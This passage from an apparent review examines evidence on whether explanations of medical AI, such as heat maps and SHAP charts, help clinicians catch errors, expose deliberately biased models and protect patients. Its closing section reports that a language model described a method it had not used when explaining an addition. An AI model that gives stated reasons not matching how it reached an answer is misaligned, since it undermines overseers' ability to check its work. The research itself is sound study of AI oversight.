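Since lesion detection did not change, the whole improvement came from X-rays without lesions. The published rates imply that radiologists correctly cleared about 68% of those X-rays without heat maps and 77% with them. The AI alone correctly cleared 40 of the 43 X-rays without lesions but detected only 5 of the 7 with lesions. The heat maps therefore probably helped by making radiologists more willing to believe the AI when it found nothing. This is a benefit, because a false alarm can send a healthy patient for a CT scan, but it is different from helping radiologists catch the AI's mistakes.

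The AI made five mistakes on the 50 X-rays. With heat maps, the average radiologist followed right advice on about 4.4 more X-rays and overruled wrong advice on about 0.35 fewer, a net gain of about four. The drop in overruling is based on just those five mistakes, and the article reports no significance test for it. The experiment therefore doesn't establish that heat maps made radiologists worse at catching errors, but it also provides no good evidence that heat maps made them better. The gap between how often participants followed right advice and how often they followed wrong advice widened by 2.8 percentage points for the radiologists and 15.6 for the factory workers.

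With the radiologists' rates and an AI that is right 80% of the time, the formula gives an accuracy of 69.5% without heat maps and 75.8% with them, a gain of about 6.4 points. The gain shrinks as the AI gets worse, and disappears when

$$a=\frac{6.9}{9.7+6.9}\approx 0.42$$

Below that, the heat maps would do more harm than good. The calculation assumes the rates stay fixed, but radiologists who kept noticing mistakes would probably become more sceptical.

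No hospital would knowingly buy a program with an accuracy of 42%, but a program that is accurate overall can still give one kind of advice that is often wrong. In the tests by Chapagai and colleagues described earlier, the findings that the chest X-ray models reported were right only 34% to 53% of the time. The 42% figure may not apply exactly to reported findings, because radiologists may follow or overrule them at different rates than they do advice in general. Still, a hospital should find out how often each kind of advice is right before it adds anything that makes the advice more persuasive.

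### How much explanations add to the advice itself

Other experiments with clinicians have mostly found that the AI's advice matters much more than the explanation attached to it. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026) describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain MRI scans, first alone, then with an AI's prediction, and finally with a saliency map as well. Their accuracy was 82.5% alone, 87.7% with the prediction and 88.5% with the map. The 0.8-point gain from adding the map was not statistically significant.

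Ud Din and colleagues nevertheless list this study among the 23 of 34 that reported positive effects on diagnostic decisions, citing the rise from 82.5% to 88.5%. Most of that rise came from the AI's prediction, so the review's count does not measure how often explanations themselves helped. The reviewed studies also tended to be small, with a median of ten clinicians.

Intensive care doctors responded in much the same way. Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, asked 86 of them to choose doses of intravenous fluid and of vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure, for patients with sepsis. Each doctor worked through 16 cases. In some they had no help, and in others they saw what other doctors had prescribed, an AI's recommended doses, or the AI's doses with a list of the inputs that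 mattered most. Compared with no help, the AI's recommendation shifted fluid doses by an average of 90 millilitres an hour without an explanation and 85 with one.

Nagendran and colleagues could measure only how much the advice influenced doctors' doses, because there is no agreed correct dose for these patients. A useful explanation might leave the average shift in dose unchanged if it made doctors accept some recommendations more readily and others less. But the doctors rated the explanations poorly, averaging about 2 on a scale of 1 to 5, and some complained that the listed inputs made no physiological sense. Doctors who rated the explanations as more useful did not follow the explained advice more closely.

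Nicolson and colleagues measured appropriate reliance directly. They asked ten clinicians, nine of them sonographers, to estimate the age of a fetus from ultrasound images. The average error was 23.5 days without help, 15.7 days with a model's estimate, and 14.3 days when the model also showed which parts of earlier images it had matched to this one. Reliance counted as appropriate if a clinician used the model's estimate when it was closer to the truth than their own, or disregarded it when it was further away. Clinicians relied on the model appropriately in 65.8% of cases without explanations and 69.2% with them. Adding explanations did not significantly improve either accuracy or appropriate reliance, and since every participant saw the explanations last, practice could account for some of the change.

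The averages also hid large differences between clinicians. With explanations, one participant's agreement with the model rose from 49% to 98%, while another's fell from 97% to 69%. Those who found the explanations helpful tended to become more accurate, unlike in the intensive care experiment, but nothing known about participants beforehand predicted who would benefit. The study had only ten participants, so these findings are only suggestive. Its model was designed to explain itself, with explanations that were part of its own calculation, so replacing post-hoc explanations with such models would not necessarily solve the problem.

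The type of explanation can matter too. In a 2024 experiment, 220 American physicians diagnosed eight chest X-rays each, with advice that was right for six and wrong for two. Some physicians saw boxes around the important areas, and others saw a typical X-ray of the suggested diagnosis. Expert radiologists had prepared both types of explanation to imitate an AI. When the advice was right, the physicians with boxes were correct 92.8% of the time, compared with 85.3% for the others. When it was wrong, the figures were 23.6% and 26.1%, a difference that was not significant. The boxes also led physicians to agree with the advice faster, whether it was right or wrong. The experiment had no group without explanations, so it can't show whether either type is better than none.

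A newer randomised study, *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025), found no advantage for explanations among doctors. It tested several types of explanation with 623 members of the public and 153 primary care physicians. The physicians did best with the AI's prediction alone, according to *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, a summary from MIT's medical engineering institute (IMES). The news site Digital Health Insights notes that their results with the prediction alone were not statistically significantly different from their results when an explanation written by a language model was added.

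Jackson, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, reviewed 45 studies with at least 30 participants each. Thirteen studies measured how explanations affected performance. Five found an improvement, six found no effect and two found a decline. The five seem to include the experiment with boxes and typical X-rays, which compared two kinds of explanation with each other. Only 2 of the 45 studies took place in real clinical settings.

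Counting studies this way gives a small experiment as much weight as a large one, and a finding of no effect may only mean that the study had too few participants. But Mishra and colleagues cite a meta-analysis, which pools results statistically, that similarly found that AI assistance improved people's performance and explanations had no additional effect. The heat maps in the radiologist experiment may therefore have worked unusually well, and a hospital should not expect a gain of 4.7 points from adding explanations to a different program.

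### How explanations can make wrong advice more persuasive

Automation bias is the tendency to accept automated advice instead of looking for information and checking it oneself. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes how strong this bias can be. Thomas Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists 50 mammograms with suggested ratings that supposedly came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build confidence, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. The experiment shows that expertise only partly protects against automation bias, although a clinic might soon stop using an AI that made so many errors.

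Explanations were supposed to protect clinicians from automation bias by giving them something to check. Hatherley and colleagues acknowledge an experiment by Mor Vered and colleagues in which explanations failed to reduce this bias and sometimes increased it. In three of the medical studies that Jackson and colleagues reviewed, wrong advice harmed clinicians' performance more when it came with an explanation. *Which explanations do clinicians prefer?* calls this the "white box paradox", in which making a system seem transparent can lead people to give it trust it doesn't deserve.

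Clinicians often don't use explanations to check the AI's advice. Rosenbacke and colleagues describe interviews in which Naiseh and colleagues asked physicians and pharmacists how they used explanations of AI advice on cancer treatment. Some skipped the explanations because they were too long, delayed the decision or seemed redundant. Others looked to them to confirm what they already thought. In a later study of 41 clinicians who prescribed chemotherapy, explanations made participants more inclined to accept the AI's recommendations but did not help them identify the incorrect ones.

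An explanation can also mislead someone who reads it carefully. *Fool Me Once?* (2024) found that explanations helped people when the explanation and the AI's advice were both correct or both incorrect, and harmed them when only one was correct. Suppose an AI wrongly reports pneumonia in a patient whose lungs look hazy because of heart failure. An explanation that correctly points out the haziness makes the wrong diagnosis more convincing, whereas a muddled one would give the doctor a reason to hesitate. More accurate explanations are therefore not always safer, because explanations also need to give readers reason to question doubtful advice.

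Ud Din and colleagues found only six studies that explicitly measured whether explanations protected clinicians from an AI's mistakes. Two reported a benefit, two reported harm, one had mixed results and one found no effect. In one of the studies that reported harm, clinicians followed 86% of the deliberately wrong predictions. In the other, a study of 28 clinicians diagnosing breast cancer, more detailed explanations reduced accuracy. Michigan Engineering's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes a trial in which explanations similarly failed to protect clinicians from deliberately biased models.

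Hatherley and colleagues reply that explanations from human colleagues can also be biased and encourage overconfidence, yet doctors rely on them in serious decisions. This is a fair objection to rejecting explanations because they sometimes mislead. But colleagues can answer follow-up questions and say when they are unsure, and doctors learn over time whose reasons to discount. A heat map should be compared with the same AI's prediction shown without it. If the map doesn't help doctors catch errors and makes some errors more convincing, the flaws in human explanations don't justify showing it.

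### When an explanation helps people catch a mistake

Explanations have sometimes reduced overreliance, as Hatherley and colleagues point out and as experiments by Vasconcelos and colleagues found. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a 2026 review, describes a study in which clinicians received both right and wrong recommendations, and explanations improved their overall performance. The performance measure combined agreeing with right recommendations and rejecting wrong ones, so it could have improved only because clinicians agreed more often. The review also lists this study among those in which clinicians sometimes relied on the AI too much.

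The factory workers are the clearest example of people who caught more mistakes with explanations. Their heat maps marked places where a circuit board seemed to differ from a faultless one, so a worker could check the marked spot for a missing component. If she found nothing wrong, she had a good reason to overrule the AI. The radiologists could check the marked spot too, but a faint shadow on an X-ray may be a lesion, a blood vessel or the end of a rib, and looking again does not always show which. Senoner and colleagues did not test this difference, but it would explain their results.

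Mishra and colleagues discuss research suggesting that explanations help most when people can use them to confirm or reject an answer. The explanations in their own study described how the AI had judged each car but gave participants no further evidence about the car. In medicine, an explanation that points to a fracture the doctor had overlooked gives her evidence about the patient that she can examine herself. A chart showing that age contributed 0.30 to a risk score gives her no such evidence, because she already knew the patient's age and cannot check whether 0.30 was the right amount.

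Even an explanation that helps clinicians check a model may cover only part of its work. *Examining explainable artificial intelligence in TNM staging with PET-CT* studied AI that determines how far a cancer has spread. One type of explanation let radiologists check the individual lesions the AI had found for errors. It didn't let them evaluate how the AI had used those lesions to determine the cancer's stage, so a radiologist might confirm every lesion and still accept the wrong stage.

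Some researchers favour explanations that show similar past cases. A dermatologist might see several earlier moles that resemble her patient's, along with their biopsy results, and weigh the evidence herself. *Beyond Proxy Metrics* (2026) summarises two experiments with non-experts by Chen and colleagues, in which examples were the only type of explanation that improved performance. Ud Din and colleagues cite a medical study in which such explanations raised accuracy from 78.8% to 80.9%. But when the advice was right, the physicians who saw a typical X-ray of the suggested diagnosis did worse than those who saw boxes. A typical case of pneumonia shows what pneumonia looks like, which most doctors already know, and a typical case can make any diagnosis look plausible. Several similar cases with different outcomes would be more informative, because they could also count against the advice.

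### Making clinicians think before they accept the advice

Hatherley and colleagues accept that explanations can encourage overreliance and propose to counter it with cognitive forcing, a term they take from Zana Buçinca and colleagues. Cognitive forcing means interrupting people at the moment of decision so that they think about the case instead of accepting the first answer they see. A program might make clinicians record their own diagnosis before it shows the AI's, or make them wait 30 seconds for the advice.

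Buçinca and colleagues found that cognitive forcing reduced overreliance, though Mishra and colleagues note that it also required more effort. In the skin disease study, Xu and colleagues found that both the public and the physicians did worse on cases the AI got wrong if they saw its suggestion first. The physicians resisted incorrect advice better than the public did, but this result qualifies the statement in MIT IMES's summary that such advice did not trip them up.

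Looking at a case before seeing the advice may not be enough to help doctors reject bad advice if they don't have to commit to a diagnosis first. In the experiment with boxes and typical X-rays, physicians had to open each image and indicate that they were ready before the advice appeared. When the advice was wrong, they still reached the right diagnosis only about a quarter of the time. They had not recorded an initial diagnosis, so nothing on the screen would have shown them that they were changing their minds.

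Clinicians who commit to an answer before seeing the AI's advice may then give good advice too little weight. The radiologists in the lung nodule study recorded their own assessments first. After seeing the AI's recommendations, they changed the number of nodules in only 27 of 140 assessments and the follow-up advice in 12. Ewals and colleagues did not measure whether they should have changed more. But Jackson and colleagues cite real deployments in which clinicians rejected AI recommendations that conflicted with their initial judgement, so patients' outcomes did not change. In the ultrasound experiment, the model's average error was 9.4 days, while clinicians who saw its estimates and explanations had an average error of 14.3 days. They disregarded the model's estimate when it was better than their own more than twice as often as they followed it when it was worse.

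The formula shows when the trade is worthwhile. If thinking first raises the share of wrong advice that clinicians overrule but lowers the share of right advice they follow, accuracy improves only when

$$(1-a)\times\text{gain in }q \;>\; a\times\text{loss in }p$$

If an AI is right 90% of the time, a one-point drop in clinicians' accuracy when its advice is right cancels a nine-point gain when its advice is wrong. Cognitive forcing is therefore better suited to an unreliable AI than to an excellent one, unless the mistakes it prevents are much more serious than those it causes. A hospital might accept a few more false alarms to avoid one missed cancer. It could also use cognitive forcing only in cases where the AI is known to be less reliable, which would save clinicians time.

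Hatherley and colleagues suggest that developers can also add friction by showing several explanations or recommendations instead of one. Ud Din and colleagues report that the two studies in which explanations improved safety both used designs meant to provoke thought. One added friction, and the other presented contrasting explanations, much as lawyers argue opposite sides of a case.

The contrast is probably essential, because several outputs that agree can make overreliance worse. In one version of the used-car experiment, participants saw the AI's overall judgement and two separate assessments, one based on the car's photographs and the other on its specifications. When the two assessments agreed, showing them reduced the share of wrong advice that participants overruled from 37.5% to 25.0%. Yet the AI was right 75% of the time whether or not they agreed, and both came from the same model.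 When the assessments disagreed, showing them made almost no difference. A clinician who sees three explanations pointing to the same spot on an X-ray might likewise mistake them for three independent opinions, although all three describe one model and don't show whether it is right.

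## Whether explanations expose biased or faulty models before patients are harmed

Explanations might also protect patients by revealing that a model is faulty. Anyone who saw that a diagnostic model relied on patients' identification numbers, as in an example from Ribeiro and colleagues, would notice that its reasons were bad. The US Food and Drug Administration shares this hope and, according to Michigan Engineering, has asked developers to make the logic of their AI as transparent as possible so that clinicians can review it.

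Even a good model makes occasional mistakes, but a systematically biased one fails a whole group of patients for the same reason each time. A developer can look for this pattern across thousands of outputs, while a clinician has only a few minutes with one patient, so an explanation that helps the developer may be useless to the clinician. Detecting a fault protects patients only if someone acts on it, so evidence that explanations help people detect faults does not show that fewer patients are harmed.

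### Clinicians working with a biased model

Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, tested whether clinicians notice when a model is biased. They recruited 457 doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states for an online experiment. Participants reviewed the symptoms, examination findings, laboratory results and chest X-rays of patients in hospital with acute respiratory failure, in which the lungs cannot take in enough oxygen or clear enough carbon dioxide. For each patient, they judged whether pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD, a lasting narrowing of the airways) were each a cause.

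Participants assessed two patients without help, then six with an AI's scores from 0 to 100 for the three diagnoses. For three of the six, the scores came from a standard model, and for the other three from a model with a planted bias. Half of the participants, chosen at random, also saw a Grad-CAM heat map for every score above 50. Nobody knew which model they were using. The trial's registration, which the website Syfrah reproduces, describes the three biases, of which each participant met one:

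- The pneumonia score was always high for patients aged 80 or over.
- The heart failure score was always high for patients with a body mass index of 30 or more.
- The COPD score was always high if the researchers had applied a certain filter to the X-ray.

Jabbour and colleagues created the age bias by training a model to predict patients' age and presenting it as a pneumonia model. Its heat maps therefore marked signs of age, such as low bone density, rather than the lungs. Jabbour told The Hospitalist, a publication for hospital doctors, that the team thought the explanations were obviously bad and expected participants to stop relying on the model.

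Without AI, participants got 73.0% of the diagnoses right. The table gives the change from that baseline in percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals.

| | Scores only | Scores and heat maps |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 (0.5 to 5.2) | +4.4 (2.0 to 6.9) |
| Biased model | −11.3 (−15.5 to −7.2) | −9.1 (−13.2 to −4.9) |

The biased models mainly led participants to diagnose diseases that patients did not have, and all three biases were toward such false positives. Heat maps did little to prevent these errors.

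When the model was biased, participants who saw heat maps were 2.3 points more accurate than those who did not, with a confidence interval from −2.7 to 7.2. Heat maps could therefore have recovered almost two thirds of the lost accuracy or reduced accuracy slightly further. The researchers' conclusion that the explanations "did not mitigate this harmful effect" is stronger than their data support, since a moderate benefit remains possible. Full protection is very unlikely, because accuracy stayed well below the baseline even with heat maps.

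Heat maps seemed to help participants about as much with the standard model (1.5 points) as with the biased ones (2.3 points). If participants had used the heat maps to recognise a biased model, they should have benefited much more from them with the biased models.

The averages give a rough idea of how much bias a hospital could tolerate. If a share $s$ of a model's predictions resembles the biased ones and the rest resemble the standard ones, the AI lowers accuracy overall when

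$$11.3\,s>2.9\,(1-s)\ \text{ without heat maps, or }\ 9.1\,s>4.4\,(1-s)\ \text{ with them.}$$

The AI stops improving overall diagnostic accuracy when the bias affects about 20% of patients without heat maps, or about 33% with them. If the bias affected a quarter of a hospital's patients, the AI would lower accuracy without heat maps and raise it by about one percentage point with them. That overall gain would hide the fault, even though the affected patients would still get much worse diagnoses than if their doctors had used no AI.

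Several features of the experiment may have made the biases harder to notice than they would be in a hospital. Each participant saw only three biased predictions, too few to reveal a pattern such as high pneumonia scores for everyone over 80. The participants were fairly young, with a median age of 34, and they treat patients rather than interpret images. Radiologists might have understood the heat maps better. Heat maps were also poorly suited to detecting the COPD bias, because a filter changes the whole X-ray rather than a particular region that a map could mark. However, doctors on a busy ward have less time to study a heat map than survey participants do.

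### Faulty explanations of sound advice

Jabbour and colleagues paired bad advice with explanations that accurately showed why it was bad. *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* (He, Ying and colleagues, 2026) instead paired an AI's ordinary advice with nonsensical explanations. The paper's neural network recommends insulin doses for hospital patients with type 2 diabetes, and Zhongshan Hospital in Shanghai has used it since December 2022. Its explanations list the ten most important items, with contributions calculated by a method related to SHAP that also assigns contributions to pairs of inputs.

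Eight clinicians chose doses unaided, then with the AI's dose, and finally with the dose and an explanation. In ten cases, the researchers replaced the real explanation, without telling the clinicians, with one made by shuffling the inputs and their contributions. Experts checked that nothing in the shuffled versions was medically plausible. The researchers measured the AI's benefit with a score that combined changes in the clinicians' accuracy and confidence. The faulty explanations reduced this benefit and sometimes turned it into a loss, especially for the four junior clinicians.

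The clinicians evidently did not ignore the explanations, but the result does not show that the faulty ones fooled them. A careful clinician who spotted the nonsense would have had reason to distrust a reasonable dose, which could have lowered her accuracy or confidence. We cannot tell from the combined score whether clinicians noticed the faults or were fooled by them. The finding is also very uncertain because it is based on eight clinicians and ten cases.

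He and colleagues conclude that explanations should agree with medical knowledge, and they had already modified theirs to do so. Doctors reviewed the explanations and helped write rules, and the software penalised explanations that broke them. One patient had received 3 units of insulin before lunch instead of 6, and his blood glucose after lunch had risen from 11.7 to 14.8 millimoles per litre. The original explanation showed this combination lowering the next recommended dose, which makes no medical sense, but the modified one showed it raising the dose.

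The network had not changed, so if it did respond to these values by recommending less insulin, the original explanation revealed a fault and the modified one concealed it. Specialists judged 74.3% of the items in the modified explanations fully correct, compared with 52.5% before, but they checked them against medical guidelines and their own expertise, not against the network. Moving explanations closer to what doctors expect makes them more convincing but less able to expose a model that has learned something doctors would reject.

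### Credible explanations and overconfidence

Babic and colleagues warn that deceptively simple explanations can create "a false sense of (over)confidence". They expect the effect to be worse among people who find probabilities difficult or who defer too readily to automated systems. An overconfident clinician is unlikely to look for the fault that the explanation was supposed to reveal.

Greater confidence is harmless if accuracy rises with it. In the main part of the insulin study, which covered 40 patients, clinicians' average confidence on a ten-point scale rose from 7.18 without AI to 7.79 when they saw the AI's suggested dose and 8.49 when they also saw an explanation. Their average error, measured against doses chosen by three specialists, fell from 1.14 units to 1.01 and then 0.89, but the improvement from adding the explanation was not statistically significant. Among the senior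 clinicians, explanations raised confidence significantly and accuracy only modestly. These results fit the warning. However, the clinicians always saw the explanations last, so they may have grown more confident simply because they had already seen the cases.

There is also evidence against the warning. Digital Health Insights reports that in the skin disease experiment by Xu and colleagues, physicians' confidence better matched whether they were right when they saw explanations written by a language model. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, which appears to describe the same experiment, reports that readers with more clinical training were much less swayed by convincing but wrong explanations, though not immune to them. Explaining a model can therefore make readers overconfident but does not always do so, and the effect probably depends on whether they know enough to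 find fault with the explanation.

### Developers looking for an unknown shortcut

Developers have used explanations to find spurious correlations, patterns that predict the answer in the training data but have no real connection to it. Ribeiro and colleagues used LIME to show that an image classifier recognised wolves by the snow behind them. However, they already knew which correlation to look for, and a developer checking a new medical model usually does not.

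Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, built faulty models on purpose to find out how much this matters. They trained networks to estimate age from X-rays of the hand, grade arthritis from X-rays of the knee and identify dog breeds. Before training, they added a signal to every image in one category, such as a hospital's tag on the hand X-rays of children who had not reached puberty. The other signals were a pattern of stripes and a blurred background. They then measured how strongly each network relied on its signal:

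$$\text{spurious score}=P\bigl(f(x+c)=j \,\mid\, f(x)\neq j\bigr)$$

Here $x$ is an image without the signal, $x+c$ is the same image with it, and $j$ is the category whose training images had the signal. The score is the probability that adding the signal switches the network's answer to $j$. Adebayo and colleagues counted a network as faulty if the score exceeded 0.85 and as sound if it was below 0.1 for every signal and category.

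They tested three types of explanation. The first was feature attribution, in the form of saliency maps. The second was concept activation, which measures how much a concept chosen by the user, such as "hospital tag", affects the output. The third was training point ranking, which lists the training images that most influenced an answer.

Saliency maps marked the tag when the researchers knew about it and explained images that contained it. On the hand X-rays, the maps of the faulty network had a similarity of 0.65 to 0.81 to an ideal map that marked only the tag, on a scale where 1 means identical and unrelated images score close to 0. But the maps of a sound network, which ignored the tag, still scored 0.46 to 0.61, so a developer who saw the tag marked could not be sure that the network used it. The maps were unreliable for the blurred background even when the researchers knew about it.

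To imitate a developer who does not suspect the tag, the researchers compared the faulty and sound networks' maps for X-rays without it. For three of the four attribution methods, the similarity was 0.35 to 0.39, which is weak by the researchers' own rule of thumb. The maps therefore differed, and these figures alone do not rule out that they could have warned a developer. But the difference would be hard to use, because a developer normally has no sound network for comparison, and a map of an untagged X-ray cannot highlight the tag.

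Adebayo and colleagues then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use. They answered on a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). The table gives the median answers for the faulty classifier.

| Explanation | Not warned about possible spurious signals | Warned |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 |
| Saliency map | 3 | 3 |
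| Concept activation | 3 | 2 |
| Training point ranking | 3 | 3 |

Only participants who received a warning and used concept activation clearly rejected the faulty classifier. But saliency maps had some effect even without a warning. People who saw them gave the sound classifier a median rating of 4 and the faulty one a 3, while unwarned people who saw no explanations gave both a 4. The maps seem to have made people hesitate, but a neutral rating of 3 might not stop a company from releasing the product.

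*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) also examines signals that the tester does not know about, but concludes that some post-hoc explanations may be able to reveal them. Hatherley and colleagues do not dispute that detection is unreliable, but they reply that explanations can still help users tell right outputs from wrong ones. They cite the experiments by Senoner and colleagues described earlier.

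### How explanations helped to uncover shortcuts in COVID-19 models

During the pandemic, many researchers reported networks that detected COVID-19 in chest X-rays very accurately. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, suspected that the training data made the task too easy. The positive images often came from one source and the negative images from another, so a network could succeed by recognising the source. DeGrave and colleagues trained networks of CheXNet's design in the same way. Their first dataset combined 408 positive X-rays, collected from published articles and websites, with more than 112,000 negative ones from a single American hospital. They investigated in four steps:

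1. They tested the networks on X-rays from Spain, where the networks lost about half of their predictive performance.
2. They produced saliency maps. These sometimes highlighted the lungs, but often highlighted the letters that mark the left or right side of an X-ray, as well as arrows and the edges of the image.
3. They trained other networks to redraw negative X-rays as positive ones and the reverse. The redrawn images had changes in the lungs that a radiologist would associate with COVID-19, but also different side markers and borders.
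4. They swapped the side markers between a positive and a negative X-ray. The predicted odds of COVID-19 moved with the marker, by more than when they swapped random patches of the same size.

The saliency maps showed the researchers which details to investigate, while the poor results in Spain could not. The final step confirmed that the networks used the markers, so the conclusion did not depend on the maps being faithful. This is compatible with the findings of Adebayo and colleagues, because DeGrave and colleagues already suspected a shortcut and were examining images that contained it.

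DeGrave and colleagues also found that testing a model at another hospital can miss a shortcut. Networks could recognise a patient's sex from X-rays in both datasets. If men tested positive more often than women in both places, a network could use sex as a clue and still perform well at the second hospital. They conclude that explanations should be a prerequisite for using such models in clinics. Their work is good evidence for giving explanations to the people who develop and test a model, but they did not study whether doctors could use the explanations.

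What an audit finds can depend on the explanation method. *Multi-centre benchmarking of deep learning models for COVID-19 detection in chest x-rays* includes saliency maps for a network's correct COVID-19 predictions. The Grad-CAM maps consistently highlighted relevant regions, often in the lower lungs, but also suggested some reliance on shortcuts. Finer maps, computed from the gradient at each pixel, also highlighted heart monitor wires, breathing tubes and annotations. These may be shortcuts, since a breathing tube is a sign that doctors already consider the patient seriously ill. Testing this would require removing the tubes from the images and running the network again.

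Critics object least to using explanations to find biased or faulty models. *Trust and accuracy*, the Schwartz Reisman Institute's summary of a talk by Ghassemi, reports that she thinks people should use explanations to audit and monitor AI systems for flaws and biases, but be suspicious of advice that looks transparent.

### Explanations that are less faithful for some patients

An explanation can also fail to reveal that a model treats groups of patients differently, because the explanation itself may be less accurate for one of them. Balagopalan, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias*, measured this for LIME, SHAP and two kinds of global surrogate model. (Ghassemi is one of the authors.) They calculated how far the fidelity for the worst-served group fell below the average:

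$$\Delta=\max_j\,(F-F_j)$$

$F$ is the share of all people for whom the explanation's prediction matches the black box's, and $F_j$ is that share within group $j$.

The largest gap was for LIME's explanations of a neural network that predicted whether law students would pass the bar exam. The explanations' agreement with the network was 21.4 percentage points lower for the worst-served racial group than on average. In the only medical dataset, which covered 21,139 intensive care stays, the corresponding gap between the average and the worse-served sex was 0.8 points. Gaps reached 3.0 points on a measure of how well the explanations reproduced the neural network's ranking of patients by risk. The medical results are much less alarming than the bar exam result, but they come from one dataset and compare only men and women.

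SHAP had no gap when it used every input, because its contributions always add up to the model's prediction. This reflects a limitation of the measure and does not prove that SHAP serves everyone equally well. In the earlier lactate example, SHAP reproduced both models' predictions perfectly but still misled the clinician about one of them. Gaps appeared when Balagopalan and colleagues restricted SHAP to fewer inputs, as developers often do to keep a chart readable.

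Balagopalan and colleagues also proved a result that matters to anyone who uses a surrogate model to check for discrimination. Let $D$ be the difference between two groups in how often a model gives a positive prediction. Then

$$D_{\text{surrogate}}-D_{\text{black box}}=\bar r_1-\bar r_0$$

where $\bar r_1$ and $\bar r_0$ are the surrogate's average errors in the two groups, counting predictions that are too high as positive and those that are too low as negative.

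Suppose a black box recommends close monitoring for 30% of men and 20% of women, while its surrogate recommends it for 25% of both. The surrogate's rate is 5 points too low for men and 5 points too high for women, which removes the 10-point gap. An auditor who examined only the surrogate would conclude that the model treated men and women alike. Comparing agreement rates would not reveal the problem either, since the surrogate could still agree with the black box for 95% of men and 95% of women, so the auditor would have to check the direction of the errors in each group.

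Hatherley and colleagues suggest reducing such biases with "just train twice", which fits a surrogate, finds the cases it gets wrong, and fits it again with more weight on those cases. Balagopalan and colleagues tried this with LIME. For neural networks, it reduced the gaps in three of four datasets, but gaps of one to two points sometimes remained. For surrogate decision trees, giving every group equal weight in the training data did not help in most datasets.

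A hospital can check whether a model treats two recorded groups differently without using a surrogate, by comparing the black box's own predictions and errors for men and women, or for patients above and below 80. A table of pneumonia scores by age would have exposed the age bias that Jabbour and colleagues planted. Explanations are more useful when the cause is something nobody has recorded, such as the style of a marker on an X-ray.

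It is also unclear how much harm unequal fidelity causes. Balagopalan and colleagues simulated an admissions officer who chose law students with the help of explained predictions. In the simulation, larger fidelity gaps led to larger differences in accuracy between decisions about men and decisions about women. But they based their assumptions about how explanations would influence the officer on experiments with a different task, and they call for studies with real users.

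### Evidence on harm to patients

No published trial appears to have randomly assigned clinicians to use the same AI with or without explanations and then measured patient outcomes. Jabbour and colleagues used written cases, and He and colleagues compared doses with those of specialists. Almost none of the studies that Jackson and colleagues reviewed took place in real clinical settings. There is therefore no direct evidence that explanations make patients safer or that they cause harm.

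Even setting aside explanations, it is uncertain whether AI helps patients with acute respiratory failure, the condition Jabbour and colleagues studied. In *Artificial intelligence-driven decision support for patients with acute respiratory failure*, Gupta, Pearce and colleagues (2025) looked for studies that compared an AI tool with a control group outside simulated settings, and they describe the tools' real-world clinical impact as unclear.

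Explanations may also improve decisions in an experiment by too little for patients to notice. In the insulin study, adding explanations reduced the average dosing error by 0.12 units, while many insulin pens adjust doses only in whole units. The average could hide a few large corrections that mattered, but dose measurements alone cannot show whether fewer patients had dangerously low blood sugar.

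A trial to settle the question would have to give both groups the same AI, with explanations for only one. Comparing an explained AI with ordinary care would not show whether any benefit came from the advice or the explanations. The trial might also have to be very large. Suppose 10% of patients suffer a serious complication when doctors use the AI without explanations, and explanations reduce this to 9.5%. A trial would need about 55,000 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual significance level. It would need still more if each doctor treated many of the patients, because patients of the same doctor tend to receive similar care.

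Researchers could run a smaller trial by measuring a harm closer to the clinician's decision, such as unnecessary antibiotics for patients without pneumonia. If explanations reduced the share of patients given unnecessary antibiotics from 20% to 16%, about 1,450 patients in each group would be enough under the same assumptions.

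## Explanations that language models write for their own answers

Chatbots run on language models, which are neural networks that learn to continue text. A doctor can describe a patient to a chatbot and get back a diagnosis with reasons. For example, it might write that fever and cough suggest an infection and the X-ray shows consolidation, so pneumonia is likely. The critics of 2021 were mostly discussing explanations that a separate procedure produces, but here the same network writes both the diagnosis and the reasons.

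Rudin's argument that a surrogate model must disagree with the black box about some patients does not apply to explanations that a language model writes, because prose is not a separate model with its own predictions. The interpretability gap also narrows, because a phrase such as "consolidation in the left lower lobe" names a finding that someone looking at a heat map would have to guess. But Babic and colleagues' central premise, that the stated reasons are not necessarily the actual ones, still applies. A language model calculates each word from billions of parameters, and it produces its explanation in the same way rather than by recording how it calculated the answer.

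### Reasoning before the answer and reasons requested afterwards

A language model writes a word or part of a word at a time, and what it has already written becomes part of the input for the next one. Reasoning written before an answer, called a chain of thought, can therefore help produce that answer. Models write a chain of thought because the user asks for it or because their developers trained them to, and it often makes their answers more accurate. A justification that the user requests after the answer cannot have influenced that answer, so it is closer to the explanations that the critics attacked in 2021.

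*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a justification of this kind. Researchers had traced the calculations inside a language model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, as it added 36 and 59. The model combined ordinary addition with something like a lookup table for adding a number near 36 to a number near 60. When asked how it had got the answer, it described adding the digits and carrying the one. A reader could still use that method to check the sum, although the model hadn't used it. Likewise, a medical explanation can give sound medical reasons for an answer even if it misdescribes how the model reached it.

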